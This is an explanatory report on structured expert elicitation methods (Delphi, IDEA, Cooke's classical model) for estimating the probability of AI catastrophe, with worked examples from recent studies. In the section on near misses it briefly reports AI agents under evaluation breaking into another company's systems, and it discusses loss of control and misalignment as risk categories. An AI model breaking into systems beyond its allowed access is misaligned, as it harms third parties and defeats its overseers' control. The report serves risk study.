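# Structured expert elicitation of AI catastrophe risk across countries

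## Why AI catastrophe risk is estimated by asking experts

Structured expert elicitation is a family of methods for obtaining probabilities from experts when they cannot be estimated from data. Organisers put precisely worded questions to a panel, follow a fixed, documented procedure designed to limit known biases, and publish a result that others can inspect. Nuclear regulators adopted these methods decades ago, and climate scientists and food safety authorities also use them. Researchers now apply them to questions about artificial intelligence, including the chance that it causes a catastrophe.

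Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe requires a threshold for what counts as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 experts, gave as examples more than one million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in financial loss, within five years. People might cause such an event deliberately by using AI as a weapon. It might also result from loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

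### The missing record

Insurers can price the risk of car accidents from past crashes. They have many years of data on many drivers, and driving changes slowly, so the share of drivers who crashed last year is a decent guide to next year's share. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophe. No AI system has killed a million people, and several years without a catastrophe provide very little information about future risk.

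Four years have passed without an AI catastrophe since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If the chance of one was the same each year, the probability of this record was 0.99⁴, or about 96%, at a risk of 1% a year, and 0.9⁴, or about 66%, at 10% a year. The record is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower figure, which should hardly change the mind of anyone who already had a view. The assumption of constant risk is also false. AI systems have changed so much since 2022 that even a long record would mostly come from systems no longer in use.

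Near misses give limited help in estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) described a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, all present in a real system. This is good evidence about a mechanism, but estimating a probability also requires judging how often such incidents will happen, how many could grow and what would stop them. The panel did not predict severe loss of control and did not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

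Analysts can narrow the gap by breaking a catastrophe into a chain of steps and measuring the steps they can. A benchmark may show how well a model finds software flaws, but it doesn't measure how much that skill raises a real criminal's chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls a direct mapping from capabilities to risk infeasible because the links between them are so complex. It proposes asking experts to estimate the missing values.

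The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Without a record to count, a probability of AI catastrophe states a degree of belief: how strongly a particular person expects the event, given what that person knows. A choice between two bets makes the idea exact. Offer an expert a ticket that pays $1,000 if the catastrophe happens by the end of 2031, or a ticket that pays $1,000 if a blind draw from an urn of 100 balls, ten of them red, comes up red. If she does not care which ticket she gets, her probability is 10%. (The winnings would be of doubtful use after some catastrophes, so this had better stay a thought experiment.)

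Degrees of belief are personal, but they must follow the rules of probability. The probabilities of an event and of its absence must add up to one. A broad event can't be less probable than a narrower one it includes, so an expert can't coherently give 5% to a catastrophic cyberattack and 3% to a catastrophe of any sort. The rules also determine how beliefs should change with new evidence, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian statistics for this reason. An expert's judgment serves as the starting belief, or prior, which is then updated with evidence such as the result of a new model evaluation.

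Suppose an expert initially puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She then sees an evaluation result that she considers twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Her odds double to 2 to 9, and her probability rises to about 18%. A colleague who reads the result the same way but began at 2% moves only to about 4%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree because the result, like most evidence about AI catastrophe, is too weak to outweigh the difference in their starting estimates.

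A single outcome also cannot show which expert was right. If no catastrophe happens, that does not prove wrong an expert who gave it a 10% probability, because she gave a 90% probability to no catastrophe. Researchers test such estimates by measuring calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a person is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events to which they give a 10% probability will happen. There will never be enough AI catastrophes to test estimates of AI catastrophe risk this way. Saeri and colleagues therefore caution that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

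### Surveys, tournaments and elicitations

Published numbers on AI risk come from three sorts of exercise, and news reports often mix them up.

An opinion survey sends one questionnaire to as many qualified people as will answer it. The best-known surveys of AI researchers reached thousands of people who had published at the field's main conferences. Respondents usually answer once and alone, without feedback or access to anyone else's reasoning. Some will have thought about the question for only a minute, so a survey is a good way to show how opinion varies across a profession but a poor way to find out what the same people would conclude after a day with the evidence.

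A forecasting tournament asks specialists or members of the public to forecast many events that will soon be settled, then scores their forecasts. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Over hundreds of questions, consistently accurate forecasters stand out, and the best are called superforecasters. This design is poorly suited to catastrophe questions. If five years pass without a catastrophe, a forecaster who gave a 1% chance of one scores 0.0001 and a forecaster who gave 10% scores 0.01, but that single result is almost no evidence about which of them judged the risk better.

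In a structured elicitation, a chosen panel of experts answers a limited set of questions using shared evidence, usually with written reasons. In many protocols, the experts then see each other's answers and arguments and may revise their own. This suits questions that no event will ever settle. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) distinguishes forecasts, which can eventually be scored, from quantities that can't be observed directly, such as the probability that an attacker with given skills defeats a given defence. A successful attack could occur whether the success rate is 5% or 80%. Much of AI risk modelling needs quantities that can't be observed directly.

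The boundaries are not strict. Organisers can add discussion to a tournament, or questions with known answers to an elicitation.

### The steps of an elicitation

There is no single correct protocol for structured expert elicitation. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) identified five for health care alone. Most protocols have the same basic structure, though, and *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014), from the European Union's food safety authority (EFSA), lists the hardest steps: framing the question, selecting the experts, eliciting their uncertainty, aggregating the results and documenting the process.

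A question put to experts should specify the event, the threshold, the dates and the conditions, such as whether governments bring in new safety rules in the meantime. Two estimates can be compared only if they cover the same event and time horizon, so a 3% chance of human extinction this century does not contradict a 10% chance of a million deaths within five years. Even small ambiguities can skew the answers. Lorenz and Fritz, who had language models play the part of experts, found a persistent gap between the models' answers and a human panel's on a ransomware question. They traced it to an unclear condition in the wording, and the gap closed when they clarified the condition and asked the models again. A dry run can catch such faults earlier. *Cooke's procedure for expert judgement*, which sets out the method of the Dutch-based mathematician Roger Cooke, has two experienced people go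 through the questions in this way and comment on anything ambiguous or missing.

Cooke's criteria for choosing experts include diversity of background, a balance of views, interest in the project and availability. Choosing experts is unusually hard for AI risk. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that too few people understand both AI development and the field where the harm would occur, such as virology or power grids.

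Many excellent scientists have never had to state a probability for something they could not measure, so the organisers train the panel by explaining what the numbers mean and letting the members practise.

**Eliciting an estimate and an interval.** In Cooke's procedure an analyst who knows probability and a specialist who knows the subject interview each expert individually. For a quantity that can take many values, they ask for quantiles. The 5% quantile is the value that the expert thinks has a 5% chance of proving too high; the 50% quantile, or median, is the value that the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Suppose the question concerns the financial loss from the costliest single AI-enabled cyberattack between 2027 and 2031. One invented answer might run:

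| Quantile | Loss (US dollars) | What the expert believes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 billion | 5% chance that the loss is smaller |
| 50% | 10 billion | Even chance that the loss is larger or smaller |
| 95% | 100 billion | 5% chance that the loss is larger |

The outer two values enclose a 90% interval. If the catastrophe threshold is 100 billion dollars, the answer also implies a 5% probability of catastrophe by this route. A second expert might give the same median of 10 billion but put the 95% quantile at 30 billion. If asked only for a best guess, the two would seem to agree, even though the second expert sees far less danger. Organisers studying catastrophe mainly want to know about the upper tail, so they need more than a best guess.

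Experts need to give only a single probability for a yes-or-no event, but organisers often ask for a range around it as well. The range is harder to interpret because a degree of belief about a one-off event, unlike an unknown success rate, has no true value that the range could contain. It is best read as the expert's guess at how far more evidence or thought might change the probability.

As feedback, the organisers show the panel how and why its answers differ. An expert who misread the question can then correct her answer, and one who knows something the others missed can tell them.

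If the organisers want a single estimate, they use a formula to combine the experts' answers. The choice of formula can change the result a good deal. If three experts give 1%, 5% and 30%, their average is 12% and their median is 5%.

A full report of an expert elicitation contains the exact questions, the make-up of the panel, each expert's anonymized answers, the reasons given, and the formula used to combine the answers. Readers who distrust the combined figure can then calculate their own.

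Structured expert elicitation is slow. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour, and there is rarely money to reconvene the panel when the evidence changes. This is a serious weakness for AI, because several new models may come out between the first round and the report.

### The biases behind the procedure

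Experts are overconfident when the intervals they give are too narrow. If an expert gives 90% intervals for twenty quantities, about eighteen should contain the true value; if only ten do, she is overconfident. One remedy is to have experts consider both extremes before they settle on a best guess. The IDEA protocol, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adopts, asks for the lowest plausible value, then the highest plausible value, then the best guess, and finally how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the two extremes.

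Organisers collect each expert's first answer before showing them anyone else's, which also guards against anchoring, the tendency for estimates to be drawn towards the first number a person sees. In a classic demonstration reported in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. An AI expert who has just read a famous colleague's estimate is in a similar position, though the colleague's number carries some information.

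When experts discuss their estimates, some may defer to colleagues with higher status. A junior researcher may hesitate to write 1% after a prizewinner has said 50%, and this reluctance will be stronger in some countries or companies than in others. Showing the panel each argument and estimate without a name weakens the effect, but cannot remove it entirely, because a few well-known people in the field are recognisable from their arguments.

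*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may also give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure. Anyone answering in late 2026 would have the Hugging Face breach in mind. Organisers can hardly tell experts to ignore the breach, since it is also evidence, but they can give everyone the same dossier, which presents it alongside less memorable material.

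These precautions help experts report what they believe, but they cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. The most serious objection to expert elicitation is therefore that skill at building AI systems may not bring any skill at predicting their effects on the world. The best reply is that decisions imply estimates anyway. A government that spends almost nothing on a danger is acting as if the danger were improbable or minor, and a documented judgment with reasons is easier to challenge than an unstated one.

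### Why states might want a joint estimate

Much of the case for eliciting estimates across countries comes from the rivalry between the United States and China. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 and China had 15%. Either country would be at a disadvantage if it held back while the other pressed ahead, so each has reason to distrust the other's estimate of the risk. It may see a high estimate as an attempt to slow it down, or a low one as an excuse to race. An estimate would be harder to dismiss if it came from experts whom both sides had accepted, under rules set before anyone knew the result. Most other countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and without a shared estimate they would have to rely on someone else's.

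A shared risk estimate will not influence governments unless they accept its source. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance credibility with political legitimacy. Some governments may also prefer to have no estimate, since an official figure of 10% would be awkward to explain to voters or industry.

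As of early December 2026, no group of rival governments appears to have commissioned a joint estimate of AI catastrophe risk. In September, the United States and China agreed to continue discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the dialogue next take up developers' duties before they release a system. The *International AI Safety Report* is closer in form to a joint estimate. Its advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, although the United States is absent from the published list. The nominees gave technical feedback on the text, and for forecasts the report drew on work by the OECD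 and the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that studies forecasting methods.

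## Delphi and IDEA: anonymous estimates revised in rounds

The nominees to the *International AI Safety Report* commented on a draft, which is different from giving a probability. Delphi is the oldest widely used procedure for getting probabilities and other numbers from a panel. Panel members answer a questionnaire separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

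Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank that then worked mainly for the US Air Force, devised Delphi around 1950. In 1963 two of them, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, published an account of an early trial. Seven experts took the role of Soviet planners and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart, without discussing the problem with one another. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, but by the end the highest answer was only about twice the lowest.

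Delphi studies still use anonymous answers and controlled feedback. Panel members may know who else is taking part, but not who gave which answer, so an expert can drop a bad estimate without embarrassment. Feedback is "controlled" because it all passes through the organisers, who usually send back the median, the spread and the reasons, and ask people with extreme answers to explain them. This gives the organisers a good deal of power, since an argument they have shortened too much is unlikely to persuade anyone.

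Organisers also need a stopping rule. Many fix the number of rounds in advance, often at two or three. Others continue until the answers stop changing, or until agreement passes a threshold. The agreement threshold is the riskiest option because it gives organisers a reason to press for agreement. If a panel is split between 5% and 40% and nobody has changed their estimate for two rounds, the split is the result, and another questionnaire would only tire the panel.

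### Learning or conforming

Estimates can converge because people have learned something or because they dislike standing out. Suppose four experts put the chance of some AI catastrophe within five years at 2%, 4%, 6% and 28%, an average of 10%. The fourth realizes from the feedback that she answered for the whole century, and corrects her figure to 4%. The average falls to 4%, and the panel's answer is better because all four experts are now answering the same question.

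If instead nobody misread anything, but each expert moves halfway towards the average out of caution, the answers become 6%, 7%, 8% and 19%. The gap between highest and lowest has halved, but the average is still 10% and the panel has learned nothing. Narrowing is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. The written reasons are a better guide, because they show whether anyone moved because of evidence or an argument.

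Experiments on questions with known answers give Delphi moderate support. In the late 1960s Dalkey had groups of students in Los Angeles answer about 350 factual questions. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimate more accurate and face-to-face discussion made it less accurate. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the later experiments in 2001 and found that Delphi panels beat a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. The panels beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

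Jan Lorenz and colleagues got a less encouraging result in Zurich in 2011. They had 144 students answer each of six factual questions five times, and showed some of them the others' answers, without reasons, between attempts. Those students' estimates converged and their confidence grew, but the group became no more accurate. Rowe and Wright advise organisers to pass on reasons too, and the Zurich result suggests why, since a number alone gives panellists no basis for deciding who should change their estimate. Even with reasons, revision works best when different panellists know different parts of the answer, which may not be the case for AI catastrophe.

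### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025 and published it in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. Of the experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

The organisers took their 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The 24 include toxic content, loss of privacy, weapons, and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

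For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, according to how likely each level seemed over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under 10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | 10,000 to 1 million |
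| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | 1 million to 100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | 100 million to 10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | 100 billion to more than 10 trillion |

An expert might put 5 points on negligible harm, 15 on minor, 40 on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. The published probability of catastrophe for a risk is the average number of points its raters put on the catastrophic level.

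The financial column has no level for losses between 10 and 100 billion dollars. Experts who tested the survey thought 10 billion was too low a threshold for catastrophe, because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The organisers raised the threshold to 100 billion but left the upper limit of the level below at 10 billion.

The experts filled in the scale for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures aimed at AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The organisers deliberately left those efforts vague and accept that experts may have pictured different policies.

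Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks came out at 10% or more. These are the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Raters | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
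| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems acquire abilities such as deceiving, designing weapons or copying themselves, and mass harm follows through misuse, misalignment or accident. The estimate for misalignment alone, where a system acts against human goals, fell from about 17% to 9% with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5%.

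Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals in the table by repeatedly resampling the panel, so the intervals indicate how far the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts. Adding a thousand such experts would narrow the intervals but would not make their shared opinion more accurate.

Between rounds, the panel saw histograms of the ratings and the written comments, along with an AI-generated summary. In the comments on misalignment, experts disagreed about what AI is as well as how likely harm is. One expected that by 2030 a leading model could do a week or more of engineering work on its own and mount sustained attacks on infrastructure, while another denied that AI has goals at all. The survey also carried each expert's answers forward to the next round, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

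Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell on the median (the supplement lists 50% for the second figure). They used this rule only for questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, which experts answered on scales from 1 to 5. Experts reached consensus on 81% of items with a median vulnerability rating of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because a median of 5 means at least half the panel chose 5, which nearly meets the second requirement.

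There was no consensus threshold for the severity estimates, and the experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is an average of their differing estimates, not a figure the panel agreed on.

**Where the experts were.** The supplement gives regions but no counts by country, and the regional table covers only 211 of the 272 experts:

| Region | Share of the 211 | Experts |
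|---|---|---|
| North America | 43% | 91 |
| Europe | 36% | 76 |
| Asia | 8% | 17 |
| Oceania | 7% | 15 |
| Middle East | 3% | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1% | 3 |
| Africa | 1% | 2 |
| Elsewhere | Under 1% | 1 |

The study's named contributors include people at two Beijing institutions, Tsinghua University and Concordia AI, but 17 experts from all of Asia are too few for a comparison between China and the United States. About 31% of the full panel rated weapons and cyberattacks, and at that rate only about five of the 17 would have done so. Although people from many countries answered, the averages mostly reflect North American and European opinion. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also worry about that risk more than their colleagues do.

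### Reading the 21.5%

The 24 figures can't be added to get the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2030, because the events can happen together. The five in the table alone add up to 89.9%, which would wrongly suggest that a catastrophe is nearly certain, and the eighteen risks of at least 10% each would add up to 180% or more, which is impossible. Some of the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competitive dynamics, the race to release systems early, is more a cause of the other catastrophes than a separate one.

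If one person held all five of those beliefs, her probability of at least one catastrophe could lie anywhere from 21.5% to 89.9%. It would be 21.5% if the other four catastrophes only ever happened along with the first, and 89.9% if no two ever coincided. If the five were independent it would be

1 − (0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872) ≈ 63%.

The study does not establish where in that range the probability of at least one catastrophe lies. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that probability, and they warn against inferring that it is high, since the outcomes are probably correlated. The averages also come from different groups of raters, so they may not be consistent with each other in the way one person's beliefs would be. Asking the whole panel for the probability of at least one catastrophe would have supplied the missing estimate.

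The definition of catastrophe matters just as much. A hundred billion dollars is roughly 0.1% of annual world output, and few people would regard its loss as equal to a million deaths. An expert could also assign the top level to an outcome with no deaths or financial loss, since "global democratic collapse" and a total surveillance state both qualify. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different ones in mind.

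The scale also does not specify the period over which losses count. One expert doubted that modest measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below 20 billion dollars a year. At that rate, losses would reach 100 billion dollars in five years, so whether they counted as a catastrophe depended on whether the expert added up the years.

All this makes comparison with forecasting tournaments difficult. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which reported its results in 2023, a catastrophe meant around 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues put the tournament estimates at between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, so their own figure for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times as high. Part of that gap must come from the definition, because far more events could kill a million people or cost 100 billion dollars than could kill a tenth of humanity. The respondents also differed, and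 only a study that put both thresholds to the same panel could separate the two effects. Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but for a figure of 21.5% that allows anything above about 2%.

### How IDEA differs from Delphi

The IDEA protocol keeps Delphi's private first estimate and revision but lets the experts talk to each other. Its name stands for its four steps. Each expert investigates the question and makes a first estimate alone. The group then discusses the estimates, usually with a facilitator. Each expert privately estimates again, and the organisers aggregate the second estimates with a formula.

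IDEA participants use discussion to clarify wording, share evidence and test arguments. They don't have to agree, because a formula combines their final estimates. This removes one source of pressure to conform, but discussion creates another, because people on a video call can hear who is senior and who is confident, which a Delphi questionnaire would hide.

In IDEA's four-part question, experts choose their own level of confidence in the range they give, so their intervals are not directly comparable. A widely used guide to IDEA, which Victoria Hemming and colleagues published in 2018, rescales each interval to a common confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a low estimate of 20%, a high estimate of 50% and a best guess of 30%, with 60% confidence in the range. To reach a 90% interval, the analyst multiplies each distance from the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end becomes 30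 − 15 = 15%, and the upper end 30 + 30 = 60%. This rescaling is a convenient convention, and the result may not match the range the expert would have given at 90% confidence. Analysts also have to cut off any part of the interval that falls below zero or rises above 100%.

### One link in a cyberattack

Researchers have mostly used IDEA in AI risk to estimate one part of a larger risk scenario. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a scenario in which a criminal group attacks an S&P 500 company. The scenario has six parts: the number of such groups, how often each attacks, the chances that a group gets in through a deceptive email, creates and installs working malware, and then steals data or money, and the damage. The experts estimated only the chance that a group creates and installs working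 malware.

Professional forecasters in an earlier exercise had put this at 25% for a group without help from AI. The new panel had to judge how much a language model would raise that probability, given the model's performance on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench records the fastest human team's time on each puzzle, a rough measure of difficulty. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked the panel how likely the group would be to succeed if that puzzle was the hardest the model could solve.

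Of 20 people invited to join the panel, 11 accepted, nine attended the two-hour online workshop, and two of those left halfway through. The organisers later dropped two more who had misread the question, which left five experts for the harder puzzles. The experts worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle, with seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

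Murray and colleagues published every estimate with its reasons, which makes it possible to watch the revisions happen. On the easiest puzzle, one member of Group B began at 75% and dropped to 30% after the discussion, while the others in that group stayed close to 25%. That looks like a misunderstanding put right. The final estimates tell a different story:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve (fastest human time) | Group A, final estimates | Group B, final estimates |
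|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The groups had the same materials and began with nearly the same estimates, but by the last puzzle they were more than 30 points apart. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that tidy puzzles reveal little about real malware, which involves many messy problems at once, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. After the discussion, one member of Group B wrote of needing to give more weight to how realistic the puzzle was and less to how hard it was.

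This could have been learning or conformity. The argument is a good one and might change anyone's mind, but Group A apparently settled on a different one, and it is hard to believe that the people persuaded by each happened to be sitting in the right group. With three people in one group and two in the other at the end, chance could explain some of the split. Still, had the organisers run only one group, they would have reported either about 72% or 38%, with deceptively close agreement around it. Running several groups in parallel and comparing them takes little extra work, guards against this risk, and would suit a panel drawn from several countries.

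The main estimate was that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 40% and 65%. For the models available in early 2025, the estimate was 30–35%. Some participants felt that taking the puzzles in order of difficulty nudged them to raise their estimate each time. Solving a harder puzzle also didn't always indicate a more dangerous model. One expert lowered their estimate from 45% to 40% between the second and third puzzles, judging that the third took longer because it was tedious and that solving it required less creativity.

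When the estimates are linked to a benchmark, analysts can look up each new model's score and read off the probability instead of reconvening the panel. This works only until models can solve every puzzle in the set, after which the benchmark cannot measure further progress.

### Nine experts and a full chain

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to whole attacks, with nine models ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies four quantities to get an expected loss per year: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The probability of success is itself a product, with one term for each stage of the attack.

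Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine risk models, which covers a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight, because a single model done with human experts takes weeks or months of part-time work. The organisers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each was asked about ten factors at five levels of AI capability, so a full set of answers was 50 best guesses, each with an interval and a reason. The experts answered in their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and then answered again.

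The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far apart two experts can be, but a guess at the number of criminals has no upper limit.

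They also checked whether experts who strayed from the group gave wider intervals, as one might expect if they knew their peers disagreed. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match between the two rankings, the nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.80, with an average of 0.38. Some held unusual views with great confidence, which does not make them wrong, since the group average might be off. Other answers were harder to defend. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

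To estimate the total loss, the analysts picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. For the human panel, a minority of very large losses pulled the average above at least three-quarters of the simulated losses. Murray and colleagues do not yet recommend using the exact totals for decisions, but they hope specific numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree.

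### The whole event or its parts

Saeri and colleagues asked experts for the probability of a final outcome and let each expert think of the routes to it, while the cyber studies asked about the steps and calculated the outcome from the answers. The two approaches fail in different ways, and the choice between them can change the estimate greatly.

Breaking a risk into parts makes better use of what people know. A malware specialist can say something useful about malware without knowing how many criminal gangs exist. It also makes disagreement easier to trace. If members of Groups A and B had given only their overall probability of a catastrophic cyberattack, readers would have seen a high number and a low one. Because the question was narrow, readers could see that the groups disagreed about whether hacking puzzles resemble real hacking, which an experiment could partly settle.

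Small parts are also easier to check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper on method, describes a test in which the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model, wrote rationales to match, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer, but a similar test would be hard to run on a single overall estimate, such as a 10% risk of catastrophe.

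However, a chain covers only the routes that somebody thought to include, and people easily overlook the rest. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with several major branches missing. People should have moved the missing branches' probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it, and professional mechanics did little better. A chain for AI catastrophe would have the same weakness, and no expert has ever observed such a catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that the researchers set the probability of unmodelled routes to zero in their cyber models for simplicity.

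Multiplying estimates also compounds their errors. If experts overestimate each of four factors by 50%, the product is about five times too high. The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each of two steps is 50%, and multiplying gives 25%, but the true rate for both steps is 41% because the attackers who pass the first step are mostly skilled. Murray and colleagues therefore asked for the probability of each step given success at the one before, which here would be 82%. This is the correct question, but it is hard to answer by intuition. Experts may also picture different attacks, so the product of their answers describes an attack none of them had in mind.

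The way organisers divide a question can raise or lower the estimate. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people tend to give a higher total when someone lists the ways an event could happen than when they judge the event as a whole. A list of 24 separate risks is prone to this effect. A long series of necessary steps tends to lower the estimate. Ten steps at a reasonable-looking 70% each give a combined probability of under 3%. Organisers could therefore choose a structure that favours the number they want, so two governments that distrust each other would have to agree on the structure before either would trust the answer.

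Part-by-part elicitation seems the better choice for misuse, where attacks follow known stages and there is data on some of the steps. It is much less convincing for loss of control, which has no agreed sequence of events and no baseline without AI from which to measure a change. An estimate of the whole event, however rough, may be the only one experts can honestly give in that case.

Where possible, the same panel could estimate both the probability of the whole event and the probability of each step leading to it. If its members put the whole event at 10% but their step probabilities multiply to 1%, either the steps leave out most of the danger or the overall figure is based more on mood than on argument. The organisers could show them the mismatch and ask which number they want to change.

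## Weighting experts by their record

Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert's final estimate equal weight. But some experts judge their own uncertainty far better than others, and Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the late 1980s to give those experts more influence. The panel answers the study's main questions and also seed questions, whose true values the organisers know or will soon know. Experts who do well on the seed questions receive more weight in the combined estimate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the method as a key support for decisions during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

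Seeds should come from the experts' own field, and nobody should be able to look up the answers. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal seed as a value that is unknown when the experts answer but becomes known later. Experts have to give a range that reflects their uncertainty, but they do not have to know the value.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early experiment in which Cooke and colleagues questioned teachers and students at a technical training institution. The teachers did significantly better on technical questions, but the two groups did about equally well on general knowledge. A general-knowledge quiz would therefore not have revealed the teachers' expertise.

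### The calibration score

For each seed, an expert states the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins, and the expert has in effect given the truth a 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% chance of landing in them. Over ten seeds she should expect about 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 hits. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, measures the gap between the expected shares (p) and the actual shares (s) as

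G = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

where N is the number of seeds and an empty bin adds nothing. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, G roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how large such gaps become by chance. The calibration score is the p-value, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large through bad luck. A high score is good.

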